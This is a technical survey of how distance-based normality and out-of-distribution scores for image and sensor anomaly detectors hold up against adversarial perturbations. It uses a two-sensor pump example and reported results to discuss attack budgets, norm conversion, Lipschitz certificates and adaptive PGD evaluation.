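# Adversarial robustness of distance-based normality and out-of-distribution scores

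## Distance-based normality scores and how they are attacked

A normality score rates how closely an input resembles data already accepted as normal. A distance-based score does this by measuring how far the input lies from that data. A detector, typically for bank fraud or industrial defects, flags every input whose score falls below a threshold. Someone committing fraud wants an abnormal input to pass and can keep changing it until it does. Adversarial robustness is a score's ability to keep working despite such changes.

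Two lines of research use these scores. In one-class classification, the task is to draw a boundary around normal examples after training on normal examples only. In out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, there is usually already a classifier trained to sort inputs into known classes. The detector has to catch inputs that belong to none of those classes, because the classifier will still give them one of its labels, often with high confidence. Some of these inputs are harder to catch than others. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) follows the usual division into near-OOD inputs, which look like the normal data but show something else, and far-OOD inputs, which also differ in appearance.

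### A detector in two dimensions

A pump with two sensors, for example, produces pairs of readings that can be treated as points in the plane. During normal running, the operator recorded (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The simplest score for a new reading is minus its distance to the nearest of these points. With a threshold of −1, the detector accepts any reading within 1 of a normal one. It flags (0, 4), which is 3 from (0, 1) and so scores −3, and accepts (0, 0.5), which scores −0.5.

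The minus sign makes a high score mean "normal", here and in every result below. Not all published scores follow this convention. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025), for example, flags an input when its score is above the threshold, so the *HALO* scores appear with the sign reversed.

### Four scores

**Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour.** Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, apply the pump rule to neural networks, with one important change: they do not measure distances between raw images. A feature extractor, the part of the network before its final classifying layer, turns the input x into a vector φ(x). They scale that vector to length 1, call the result z, and compare it with the vectors of the training images:

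S(x) = −‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

Here z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest training vector, and the double bars mean straight-line length. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, k is set to 50. A larger k keeps one stray training image from making everything around it look normal.

Two-dimensional examples make this score look easier to use than it is in high dimensions. *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ghosal, Sun and Li, 2024) considers 50,000 points scattered at random in a unit cube of 2,048 dimensions. A smaller cube needs sides of about 0.9958, nearly the full width of the space, to enclose the ten nearest neighbours of a test point, so near and far points are at almost the same distance. The score does work on trained features, which are not scattered at random, but it depends on those features to keep near and far points distinct.

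**Mahalanobis distance.** Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, replace the stored points with a summary. For each class c they compute the mean feature vector μ_c. They also compute one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which records how widely the features spread in each direction. With z now standing for the unscaled feature vector, the score is

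S(x) = −min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Strictly, this is the squared distance, though most papers omit "squared". The factor Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where normal data varies little. The pump readings can serve as their own features. Their mean is (0, 0) and their variances are 2 and 0.5, so a reading (a, b) scores −(a²/2 + 2b²). The reading (0, 4) therefore scores −32 and (5, 0) scores −12.5, although both are a distance of 3 from the nearest normal reading.

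The formula treats each class as a Gaussian cloud and assumes that all the clouds have the same shape. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found that many image networks break this assumption because the lengths of their feature vectors vary far more than a Gaussian would allow. In those networks, short vectors get high normality scores whatever the image shows, and plain black or single-colour pictures pass as normal. They propose scaling every vector to length 1 before computing the score, as Sun and colleagues do.

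**Relative Mahalanobis distance.** Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, fit one more Gaussian, with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀, to all the training data regardless of class. They then subtract the distance to it:

S(x) = −min_c [ MD_c(z) − MD₀(z) ]

MD_c is the squared Mahalanobis distance to class c, and MD₀ is the squared distance to the overall Gaussian. Their difference amounts to a likelihood ratio that measures how much better the Gaussian for class c fits the input than the overall Gaussian does. The subtraction removes the contribution of directions in which the classes do not differ. When Ren and colleagues treated CIFAR-100 as normal and CIFAR-10 as OOD, the OOD images stood out in the 120 directions of largest variance. The many remaining directions added similar amounts to the distances of both groups and obscured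 this difference.

The same subtraction can also hide an anomaly without any attack. If the pump has a second normal mode, with the same four readings shifted to centre on (10, 0), the overall variance of the second reading is still 0.5. The terms in b therefore cancel, and (0, 4) gets exactly the same score as the normal reading (0, 1). However, a reading at (5, 0), halfway between the modes, scores −12.5 and stands out clearly. With only one class, the two Gaussians coincide and every input scores 0, so the relative score is useless for one-class problems.

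**Signed distance.** Béthune, Novello and colleagues (2023), in *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, work on raw inputs. Let 𝒳 be the region that normal data can occupy and ∂𝒳 its boundary:

S(x) = +d(x, ∂𝒳) if x lies inside 𝒳, and −d(x, ∂𝒳) if it lies outside

where d is the straight-line distance to the closest boundary point. Nobody knows the true region in practice, and a network has to learn an approximation. For the pump, suppose that it is the disc of radius 2 around the origin.

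The other three scores are normally computed on features. The table shows three of the four scores for the one-mode pump, with thresholds chosen to give round numbers. The last two rows give the shortest distance each anomaly must move to be accepted.

| | Nearest neighbour (k = 1), threshold −1 | Mahalanobis, threshold −8 | Signed distance, threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of (0, 0.5) | −0.5 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
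| Score of (0, 4) | −3 | −32 | −2 |
| Score of (5, 0) | −3 | −12.5 | −3 |
| Shortest move for (0, 4) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Shortest move for (5, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Scores from different columns are not comparable: −32 and −2 are equally far from acceptance.

### AUROC and FPR95

Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC and FPR95. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen normal input scores higher than a randomly chosen anomaly, so random guessing gives 50%. FPR95 is the share of anomalies that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal inputs. Setting this threshold requires only normal data.

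Suppose ten normal inputs score −1, nine score −3 and one scores −7, while four anomalies score −2, −4, −6 and −8. The ten inputs at −1 score higher than all four anomalies (40 pairs), the nine at −3 score higher than three each (27 pairs), and the one at −7 scores higher than only the anomaly at −8 (1 pair). The normal input therefore scores higher in 68 of the 20 × 4 = 80 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 85%. For FPR95, a threshold of −3 accepts nineteen of the twenty normal inputs. It also accepts one of the four anomalies, the one at −2, so FPR95 is 25%.

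The relative score of Ren and colleagues raised AUROC from about 75% to 81% in the CIFAR-100 comparison above. FPR95 can vary much more. Müller and Hein ran the ordinary Mahalanobis score on two strong ImageNet classifiers with the same OOD images, so that only the features differed, and FPR95 was 58.2% for one and 31.3% for the other.

### Two directions of attack

An attacker could tamper with the pump's sensor signal so that the faulty reading passes. Moving the reading from (0, 4) to (0, 3) raises its nearest-neighbour score from −3 to −2. Moving it further to (0, 2) raises the score to −1, and the detector accepts it even though the pump is as faulty as before.

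That last condition matters because accepting the input would be correct if the change had made it normal. Image researchers therefore cap the change at a size that leaves the picture's content intact. The cap is the attack budget, ε, and it needs a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of a change. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length and the l∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so the change (3, 4) has size 5 in l2 and 4 in l∞. Comparing budgets in different norms requires converting them first. The attack on the pump used an l2 budget of 2. With ε = 1.5, it would have stopped at (0, 2.5), with a score of −1.5, and failed.

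Stoica and colleagues write both possible attacks as one search over changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε:

- An evasion attack starts from an anomaly and makes S(x + δ) as large as possible.
- A false-alarm attack starts from a normal input and makes S(x + δ) as small as possible.

Causing a false alarm on the pump requires moving the point (0, 1) straight up by slightly more than 1. Lyons Keenan and colleagues illustrate evasion with a self-driving car that should slow down in fog, an OOD condition. An attacker who alters the camera feed can make the fog look familiar, so the car does not slow down.

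With the invented scores, if an attacker adds 2 points to every anomaly, the four anomalies score 0, −2, −4 and −6. AUROC drops from 85% to 60%, and FPR95 doubles to 50%. If the attacker also takes 2 points off every normal input, AUROC falls to 36%, which is worse than chance. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* that attacking both normal inputs and anomalies effectively doubles the attacker's budget. An AUROC measured under attack is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which inputs the attacker changed. Protection against attacks in one direction also does not carry over to the other. Lyons Keenan and colleagues note that detectors trained only on attacked outliers remain vulnerable to attacks that cause false alarms.

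### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has access to the whole detector, including the network's weights, the stored vectors or class means, and the threshold. The attacker can therefore compute the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the score fastest, and follow it step by step, as projected gradient descent (PGD) does. A black-box attacker lacks this access but can submit inputs and observe the responses, or build the attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the real detector.

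Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested direct and transferred attacks on their own detector, trained on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC was 94.3% without an attack and 86.2% when they attacked the anomalies directly. Under attacks transferred from seven other models, it was between 91.4% and 94.0%. Part of that gap may come from the number of gradient steps rather than from access to the detector, since the direct attack took 100 steps and the transferred ones took one.

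Keeping a detector's details secret can also give very little protection. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reports a test on a Mahalanobis detector for CIFAR-10 that caught every altered image when the attack ignored the detector. When the attack took the detector into account, the detection rate fell to 0%. The rate also fell to 0% for a second Mahalanobis detector, fitted to separate data, that the attacker had never seen, so knowing the type of detector was enough. However, the changes to the images were large and the network was small.

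### Lipschitz constants and certificates

How much can an attacker gain from a given budget? That depends on how steeply the score can rise. The Lipschitz constant L of a score is the smallest number for which

|S(x) − S(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs. The function f(x) = 3x has L = 3. The nearest-neighbour score on raw pump readings has L = 1, so a move of length 2 can never gain more than 2 points. The squared Mahalanobis score has no finite constant over the whole plane, because it gets steeper the further out one goes.

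Feature extraction complicates this because the attacker changes the input, while the detector measures distance in feature space. Suppose that a feature extractor multiplies both pump readings by 100 and the operator rescales the threshold to match. The attacker still needs the same change to the input, because all distances have grown by the same factor. But a trained network stretches some directions more than others. If it stretches distances by 100 only along some path from the anomaly towards the normal data, a tiny step along that path moves the anomaly a long way in feature space.

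Limiting how much a map stretches distances is not sufficient either. The map that sends (a, b) to (a, 0) never lengthens a distance, but it sends the faulty reading (0, 4) and the harmless reading (0, 0) to the same point, which is an extreme case of feature collapse. A bi-Lipschitz map avoids both faults because it stretches and shrinks distances by no more than fixed factors. For example, the map that sends (a, b) to (3a, b/2) never more than triples a distance or reduces it to less than half.

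If the score's Lipschitz constant L is known, the detector's builder can prove that no change within the budget moves the score past a stated value. This proof is called a certificate. Béthune and colleagues use L = 1, so a change δ can shift the score by at most ‖δ‖. The faulty reading at (0, 4) has a signed distance of −2. With a budget of 1.5, its score cannot rise above −0.5, so it stays below the threshold of 0 whatever method the attacker uses. With a budget of 2, the certificate no longer rules out a successful attack, and moving the reading straight down to (0, 2) succeeds.

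## How an attack budget is stated and compared

With a large enough budget, an attacker can turn any anomaly into a copy of a normal input, so a robustness result means little without its budget. A complete budget specifies the norm, the radius ε, the scale and resolution of the inputs, which inputs the attacker changes (anomalies, normal inputs or both), and the attacker's access to the detector. This budget limits only changes to test inputs, so if the attacker can also contaminate the data used to update the detector, that contamination needs a separate limit.

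### How a missing item changes the result

A radius defines an attack budget only together with a norm. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.5 in l2 could be a faint disturbance spread over thousands of values. In l∞, a radius of 0.5 is enough to turn every image into the same plain grey, because no value is more than 0.5 from the middle of the scale. Even methods with the same design are hard to compare across norms. ALOE and RATIO, two ways of training robust OOD detectors, optimise the same objective, but ALOE limits the attack in l∞ and RATIO in l2. Lyons Keenan and colleagues work in l∞, so they compared their detector with ALOE only.

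Robustness at a small radius does not imply robustness at a larger one. Azizmalayeri and colleagues criticise earlier work for testing CIFAR-10 detectors at an l∞ radius of 1/255, even though people still see the same picture at 8/255.

Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers divide these values by 255, so 8/255 means eight steps of the stored value. Many networks then standardise the values. Dividing them by a standard deviation of 0.25 makes every change four times as large, so an attack of size 8/255 becomes one of about 0.125. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) limits its attacks to 8/255 and later describes a stronger one as ε = 16. This presumably means 16/255, because a budget of 16 on a scale from 0 to 1 would let any image become any other.

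Image resolution matters mainly for l2 budgets. Enlarging a 32×32 image to 224×224 by repeating each pixel 49 times leaves the l∞ size of a perturbation unchanged but multiplies its l2 size by 7. Papers therefore need to state whether an l2 budget applies before or after any resizing.

Results can depend heavily on which inputs are attacked. Azizmalayeri and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis score on features from a vision transformer, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and an l∞ budget of 8/255. AUROC was 99.5% without an attack. It fell to 49.5% when they attacked the anomalies, 13.6% when they attacked the normal images and 0.0% when they attacked both. For ATOM, a detector trained on attacked outliers, with CIFAR-100 as the normal data, AUROC was 72.8% when they attacked the anomalies and 8.9% when they attacked the normal images.

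The attacker's access to the detector makes a similar difference. For Azizmalayeri and colleagues' own detector, the gap between direct and transferred attacks widens when the attacker perturbs both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs. AUROC was then 69.3% under the direct attack, which again took more steps, and at least 86.5% under the transferred attacks.

### Converting between norms

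An l∞ budget of ε lets the attacker change each of the d values in an input by up to ε. The l2 size of the change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. That sum is at most dε², so

‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε√d

An attack reaches this limit by changing every value by exactly ε. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes close, because its single gradient step adds or subtracts ε at every value except where the result would fall outside the pixel range.

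A 32×32 colour image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and √3,072 is about 55.4. An l∞ budget of 8/255 (0.0314) therefore permits an l2 change of up to 0.0314 × 55.4 = 1.74. A 28×28 grey image has 784 values, and √784 is 28, so an l∞ budget of 4/255 (0.0157) permits an l2 change of up to 0.0157 × 28 = 0.44.

An l2 certificate of radius r covers every l∞ attack with ε ≤ r/√d, because the l2 size of such an attack cannot exceed r. The last column of the table gives this bound for r = 0.5.

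| Input | √d | l∞ budget | Largest l2 change permitted | l∞ radius covered by an l2 certificate of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28×28, grey | 28 | 4/255 | 0.44 | 4.6/255 |
| 32×32, colour | 55.4 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 2.3/255 |
| 224×224, colour | 388 | 4/255 | 6.09 | 0.33/255 |

The bottom row uses the usual input size for ImageNet networks. Its l∞ budget is half that of the row above, but it permits an l2 change 3.5 times as large. At this input size, the l2 certificate of 0.5 covers only l∞ changes smaller than one step of a stored colour value, so it gives no useful protection against l∞ attacks.

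The converted radius is safe but can be too small. The faulty pump reading at (0, 4) is 2 outside the disc of radius 2, so dividing by √2 gives an l∞ radius of 1.41. An l∞ attacker actually needs a budget of 2, because changing the first coordinate does not help. For a reading at (2.83, 2.83), which is also 2 outside the disc, 1.41 is exact because the shortest path to the disc changes both coordinates equally.

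An l∞ certificate of 8/255 covers an l2 radius of only 0.031, the same number in decimal form, because an l2 attacker may use the whole budget to change one input value. Multiplying by √d would give 1.74, which overstates the radius covered. The same conversion applies to a certified AUROC, which is a lower bound that holds for every attack within its stated budget.

### Fixed budgets and smallest budgets

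Most papers on robust OOD detection report AUROC at one fixed budget. The alternative is to search for the smallest change that moves each anomaly across the threshold.

In the pump example, the detectors compare differently at different budgets, so results at a single budget are incomplete. At a budget of 0.5, all three detectors compared earlier catch both anomalies, (0, 4) and (5, 0), and look equally good. At 1.5, only the Mahalanobis detector fails, because it accepts (5, 0) after a move of 1. At 2.5, the signed-distance detector still catches (5, 0), while the other two catch neither anomaly. A detector that withstands attacks at the chosen ε may fail at a slightly larger one.

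The smallest budget that gets an anomaly past the detector shows the margin, but it depends on the threshold. Tightening the nearest-neighbour threshold from −1 to −0.5 raises this budget from 2 to 2.5 for both anomalies. The score itself is no better, and the detector now flags harmless readings that lie between 0.5 and 1 from the nearest recorded one. AUROC is unaffected by such a change because it doesn't depend on a chosen threshold. An average of smallest budgets can also hide a few anomalies that pass after a tiny change, which are the ones an attacker would choose.

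Both kinds of result are also only as reliable as the attack used to produce them. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) uses DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that will fool a classifier. DeepFool treats the boundary between classes as flat and moves the input straight toward it. Where the boundary curves, the change it finds may be larger than necessary, which makes the classifier appear more robust than it is.

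A curve over many budgets avoids most of these problems. If the threshold comes from unaltered normal inputs and the attacker changes only anomalies, FPR95 at budget ε is the share of anomalies whose smallest successful change is at most ε. Azizmalayeri and colleagues plot AUROC against the budget, with separate curves for attacks on normal images, on anomalies and on both. Li and colleagues also plot FPR95, and they criticise Azizmalayeri and colleagues for omitting it. When Li and colleagues strengthened the attack to ε = 16, FPR95 doubled while AUROC fell by only 6.72%. If the attacker also changes normal inputs, computing FPR95 from the altered inputs means resetting the threshold after the attack, which the operator of a working detector cannot do.

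### The separation test

Some attack budgets are too large for any score to be robust. If a normal input and an anomaly lie within 2ε of each other, an attacker with budget ε can move either one to their midpoint. The score has only one value there, so the altered anomaly passes as normal if that value is above the threshold, and the altered normal input causes a false alarm if it is below.

The normal pump reading (0, 1) and the faulty reading (0, 4) are 3 apart, so a budget of 1.5 is too large for any detector to classify both correctly under attack. An attacker can move either reading to (0, 2.5), where the signed distance is −0.5. The certificate for the faulty reading still holds at this budget, but the detector also flags the altered normal reading. If the attacker can change only anomalies, the limit is looser, and correct classification becomes impossible only when the two inputs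 lie within ε of each other.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, prove a converse. They call data r-separated if inputs from different classes are always at least 2r apart. With two classes, here normal and anomalous, their construction is

f(x) = [ d(x, anomalies) − d(x, normal data) ] / 2r

Each distance changes by at most the length of the move, so f has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r. A normal input is at distance 0 from the normal data and at least 2r from the anomalies, so f is at least 1 there. A move of length r lowers f by at most 1, so the score cannot become negative. By the same argument, an anomaly's score cannot become positive. A smooth score that resists attacks of size r therefore exists whenever the data is r-separated, though building this one requires knowing where the anomalies lie.

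Yang and colleagues measured the smallest l∞ distance between images with different labels in each of four datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits, SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of the ImageNet classes. The last column below gives half the training-set distance, which is the ε at which the 2ε test starts to fail.

| Dataset | Usual ε | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from test to training set | Limit on ε |
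|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 (27/255) |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 (12/255) |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 (23/255) |

All four datasets pass at the usual budgets, after Yang and colleagues set aside a handful of duplicates and very noisy images. These distances apply directly to one-class problems in which one class is normal and the rest are anomalous, but OOD tests that take anomalies from another dataset need new measurements. The distances also don't show whether a dataset passes at l2 budgets, because an l∞ distance of 0.212 guarantees only an l2 distance of at least 0.212, although the actual l2 distance is probably much larger. Each figure describes the closest pair in a finite sample. Unseen images may lie closer together, though a single close pair would hardly affect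 AUROC.

Other datasets can fail even when r is tiny. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) reports the same kind of measurement on thirteen datasets, with r set to 0.00001. Eight were separated, but the other five contained nearly identical examples with different labels. In the worst case, 32% of the examples had to be removed to separate the rest.

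Passing the test shows that a robust score exists, but a given detector may not have one. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) describes inputs that lie far from every other class but even further from other examples of their own. A nearest-neighbour score can get such an input wrong without any attack. The separation distance is also a poor guide to the budget for which a network should train. In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022), the best overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from training with perturbations less than a fifth as large as the separation limit, while on a two-dimensional dataset the best size was about twice the limit.

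### Should a detector accept an altered normal input?

The 2ε test treats flagging a normal input that an attacker has slightly altered as a mistake, though not everyone agrees that it is one. Li and colleagues want the detector to accept such inputs because attackers could otherwise flood the operator with false alarms. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also define flagging them as an error, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that a small change doesn't alter the content, so the correct answer stays the same.

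Lorenz and colleagues attacked image classifiers with altered versions of normal test images, then measured how well 16 detectors could tell these from the originals. They count flagging an altered image as success because they see the detector's job as protecting the classifier. On CIFAR-10, their PGD attack fooled the classifier on 99.88% of the images, so a detector that accepted an altered image almost always let a wrong label through. Their position is hard to reconcile with the definition they adopt, under which a small change leaves a normal image normal.

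The ranking of detectors can reverse depending on whether accepting or rejecting an altered image counts as an error. The table uses CIFAR-10 results from Lorenz and colleagues for PGD at 8/255, with each threshold set to accept 95% of unaltered images. The middle column gives the share of altered images that each detector accepted, which Lorenz and colleagues count as errors. The last column gives the share it rejected, which Li and colleagues would count as errors instead.

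| Score | Errors if the detector should flag altered images | Errors if it should accept them |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 49.0% | 51.0% |
| k-th nearest neighbour | 64.9% | 35.1% |

Mahalanobis ranks first under one rule and last under the other. Lorenz and colleagues attacked only the classifier, so neither column measures resistance to a deliberate attack on the detector.

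Counting flags as successes also makes some results look better than they are. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the Mahalanobis score separated PGD-altered images from the originals with an AUROC of 99.95%. The AUROC was 52.93% for FGSM at the same budget of 4/255, and 49.18% for DeepFool, which fooled the classifier every time. PGD evidently left conspicuous traces in the network's features, but an attacker who wanted to avoid the detector could have used DeepFool instead.

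Like Lorenz and colleagues, Li and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis score on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network and PGD at 8/255. They compared altered normal images with altered OOD images and counted a higher score for the normal image as correct. AUROC fell from 96.84% without an attack to 73.58% with one. The 84.48% that Lorenz and colleagues report is not directly comparable, because it rises when altered normal images score lower, which makes Li and colleagues' AUROC fall.

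Li and colleagues' detector aims to keep those scores high. They train a feature extractor on altered images and map the features onto two curved spaces, one spherical and one hyperbolic. They also use sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for network weights whose training error stays low when the weights shift slightly. The score is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour. The detector's AUROC, averaged over clean images and five attacks, was 94.83%, against 87.36% for Azizmalayeri and colleagues' detector. Most of the gain came from training on altered images. The average dropped to 80.37% without that training, but only to 94.48% without sharpness-aware minimisation. Sharpness-aware minimisation smooths the training error as the weights change. It doesn't limit how much the score changes with the input, so it gives no Lipschitz constant and no certificate.

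These results may also reflect a weaker attack. Li and colleagues measured an AUROC of 79.63% for the rival detector under PGD, while Azizmalayeri and colleagues had reported 69.3%. Both evaluations used CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and attacked both in-distribution and OOD images. Li and colleagues used 10 gradient steps and Azizmalayeri and colleagues used 100, but the OOD images also differed.

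Much of the disagreement over whether a detector should flag slightly changed inputs depends on what happens to the inputs it accepts. A one-class detector on a pump passes nothing to a classifier, so there is little reason to flag a harmless reading that has changed only slightly, unless the operator wants to know about tampering. There is more reason to flag small changes when the detector guards a classifier that they can easily fool.

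*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) proposes that when a classifier can decline to answer, the penalty for rejecting an altered input should fall as the alteration grows. One of its penalty rules is 1 − r/ε, where r is the size of the alteration. With ε = 0.4, the penalty is 0.95 for rejecting an image altered by 0.02 and 0.25 for rejecting one altered by 0.3.

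Chen and colleagues use CCAT, a training method for classifiers that can reject inputs, to show why results can mislead when rejecting altered inputs never counts as an error. Under that rule, CCAT reached a robust accuracy of 75.50% on MNIST with an l∞ budget of 0.4, while rejecting only 1.82% of unaltered images. Yet for 99.30% of the test images, a change as small as 0.02 could trigger a rejection. Chen and colleagues recommend plotting the error against a fraction α of the budget ε. A rejection counts as an error for changes up to αε but not for larger ones, while a wrong label always counts. At α = 1 the curve gives the result under the strict rule of Li and colleagues, and at α = 0 rejecting an altered input is never an error. The curve applies to normal inputs only, since a detector should flag an altered anomaly whatever the size of the change.

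## Testing a score by attacking it directly

A detector accepts or flags an input by comparing its final score with a threshold, so a robustness test has to attack that score. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the detector and aimed at its actual score.

### The standard attack

The usual method is PGD. For an anomaly x and a budget ε, it works as follows:

1. Pick a random starting point within ε of x.
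2. Compute the gradient of the final score with respect to the input, working back through every stage of the detector.
3. Take a short step in the direction that raises the score.
4. If the step ends outside the budget, move to the nearest permitted point. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Restart from other random points and keep the altered input with the highest score.

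A false-alarm attack lowers the score instead. The tester has to keep the worst result for each input across all runs. If one run hides half the anomalies and a second run hides the other half, the detector has failed on all of them, although each run alone shows a 50% failure rate.

The pump's Mahalanobis detector accepts readings that score −8 or higher. A faulty reading at (5, 3) scores −30.5. Suppose the attacker has an l2 budget of 2.6, takes steps of length 1.3 and, to keep the arithmetic simple, starts from the reading itself.

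| | Reading | Distance from (5, 3) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (5, 3) | 0 | −30.5 |
| After step 1 | (4.5, 1.8) | 1.3 | −16.6 |
| After step 2 | (3.81, 0.70) | 2.59 | −8.2 |
| After step 3, before projection | (2.76, −0.07) | 3.80 | −3.8 |
| After step 3, after projection | (3.47, 0.90) | 2.6 | −7.6 |

The detector accepts the last reading. If the attacker had used the whole budget in one step along the first gradient direction, the reading would have ended at (4, 0.6) with a score of −8.72, and the detector would have flagged it. The best direction changes as the reading moves, so PGD recomputes the gradient after every step.

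For an l∞ budget, PGD normally uses only the sign of the gradient, so each pixel value moves up or down by the same amount. The projection then clips the value to within ε of the original and to the valid pixel range. Azizmalayeri and colleagues set the step size to 2.5ε divided by the number of steps. With ε = 8/255 and ten steps, each value moves by 2/255 per step. The steps add up to 2.5ε, which is enough to cross the permitted range from −ε to +ε.

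### Why attacking the classifier is not enough

A classifier's loss measures how wrong its label is, so changing an input along the gradient of that loss pushes the classifier towards a different label. The same change may raise the normality score, lower it or barely affect it. An anomaly from outside the known classes has no correct label to attack.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues compared attacks on the classifier with attacks on the detector, using OSAD, a defence that combines training on attacked images with layers that remove noise. OSAD's original evaluation had included attacks only on the classifier. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, OSAD's AUROC was 82.7% without an attack, 81.3% when they attacked the classifier and 54.4% when they attacked the detector. The attack on the detector harmed the classifier less, leaving it with 77.7% of the images labelled correctly, compared with 41.9%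 under the attack on the classifier.

An attacker may also need to fool the classifier and the detector at once. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) proposes a detector that combines three signals from an image classifier: the overall strength of its outputs, how close its prediction is to changing, and how much the prediction shifts when the image is flipped or cropped. The detector does not measure distance to normal data, but distance scores can be tested the same way. Under ten attacks aimed only at the classifier, TriScore had a higher average AUROC than 15 other detectors on all four networks tested, although its averages were only between 62.1% and 72.0%.

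They then ran an adaptive attack on 2,000 normal ImageNet images for each network, aiming to change the label while keeping the normality score high. Each step combined two gradients, scaled to the same length, and weighted the detector's gradient by λ. The attack used 40 steps at an l∞ budget of 4/255 and no restarts. The table gives the percentage of images that the classifier mislabelled and the detector accepted, with the detector's threshold set to flag 5% of unaltered images.

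| Network | λ = 0 (classifier only) | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% | 24.2% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 14.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 82.4% | 86.5% | 20.2% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 21.6% |

At the best weight for each network, between 86% and 99% of images got through. On Swin-T, the figure was 16% when the attack targeted the classifier alone. The last column shows that an adaptive attack can also give misleading results. A tester who tried only λ = 4 would have wrongly concluded that the detector stops most attacks, because that setting gives too little weight to changing the label.

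Gursoy and Mansard state that TriScore is not robust to an attacker who knows the detector. Images altered to get past TriScore also got past five other scores, which the attack had not targeted, at least 99% of the time. These results concern a detector that guards a classifier and don't measure how easily an attacker could hide an image that was anomalous to begin with.

### The 2022 re-evaluation

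Earlier papers on robust OOD detection often attacked only the classifier, used very small perturbation budgets or left the normal images unperturbed. Azizmalayeri and colleagues retested seven kinds of existing model with what they call an end-to-end attack, in which the gradient runs from the detector's final score back to the pixels. They used PGD with an l∞ budget of 8/255 and averaged the results over eight OOD datasets, from handwritten digits to photographs of birds. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the best earlier method had an AUROC of 64.8% when they attacked only the anomalies. When they attacked the normal images as well, the best earlier method reached 41.5%, below the 50% expected by chance.

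The Mahalanobis score on vision transformer features had one of the largest drops in AUROC. The table repeats its CIFAR-10 result at 8/255 and adds results for a smaller perturbation budget and for other normal data.

| Normal data | l∞ budget | No attack | Anomalies attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 99.5% | 57.1% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 99.5% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
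| CIFAR-100 | 4/255 | 95.1% | 32.7% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 95.1% | 27.9% | 0.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 4/255 | 95.4% | 20.8% | 0.0% |

A result of 0.0% means the attack has reversed the ranking almost completely. Azizmalayeri and colleagues consider attacks on one side more realistic, so the column for attacked anomalies is more useful for judging evasion.

The CIFAR figures in that column may still be too favourable to the detector, because the attack used ten steps and a single random start. The check that ten steps were enough covered two of the earlier defences, but not the vision transformer. The TinyImageNet test used 100 steps.

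### Attacking nearest-neighbour scores

The distance to one stored vector has a usable gradient. A nearest-neighbour score is harder to attack because a different stored vector may become the nearest after any step, and the gradient then abruptly changes direction.

An attacker can avoid this by picking one stored normal vector and moving towards it. For k = 1, the attacker only has to get close enough to that vector, because the distance to the nearest vector is never larger than the distance to the chosen one. For k = 50, the attacker has to get close to fifty stored vectors at once.

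Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, train a substitute instead. Their target detects manufacturing defects by comparing photographs with only a few normal images. The pretrained network DINOv2 divides each photograph into 1,024 patches and turns each into a vector. The detector measures the distance from each patch to the nearest patch in the normal images, then averages the largest 1% of these distances. The normality score is the negative of that average.

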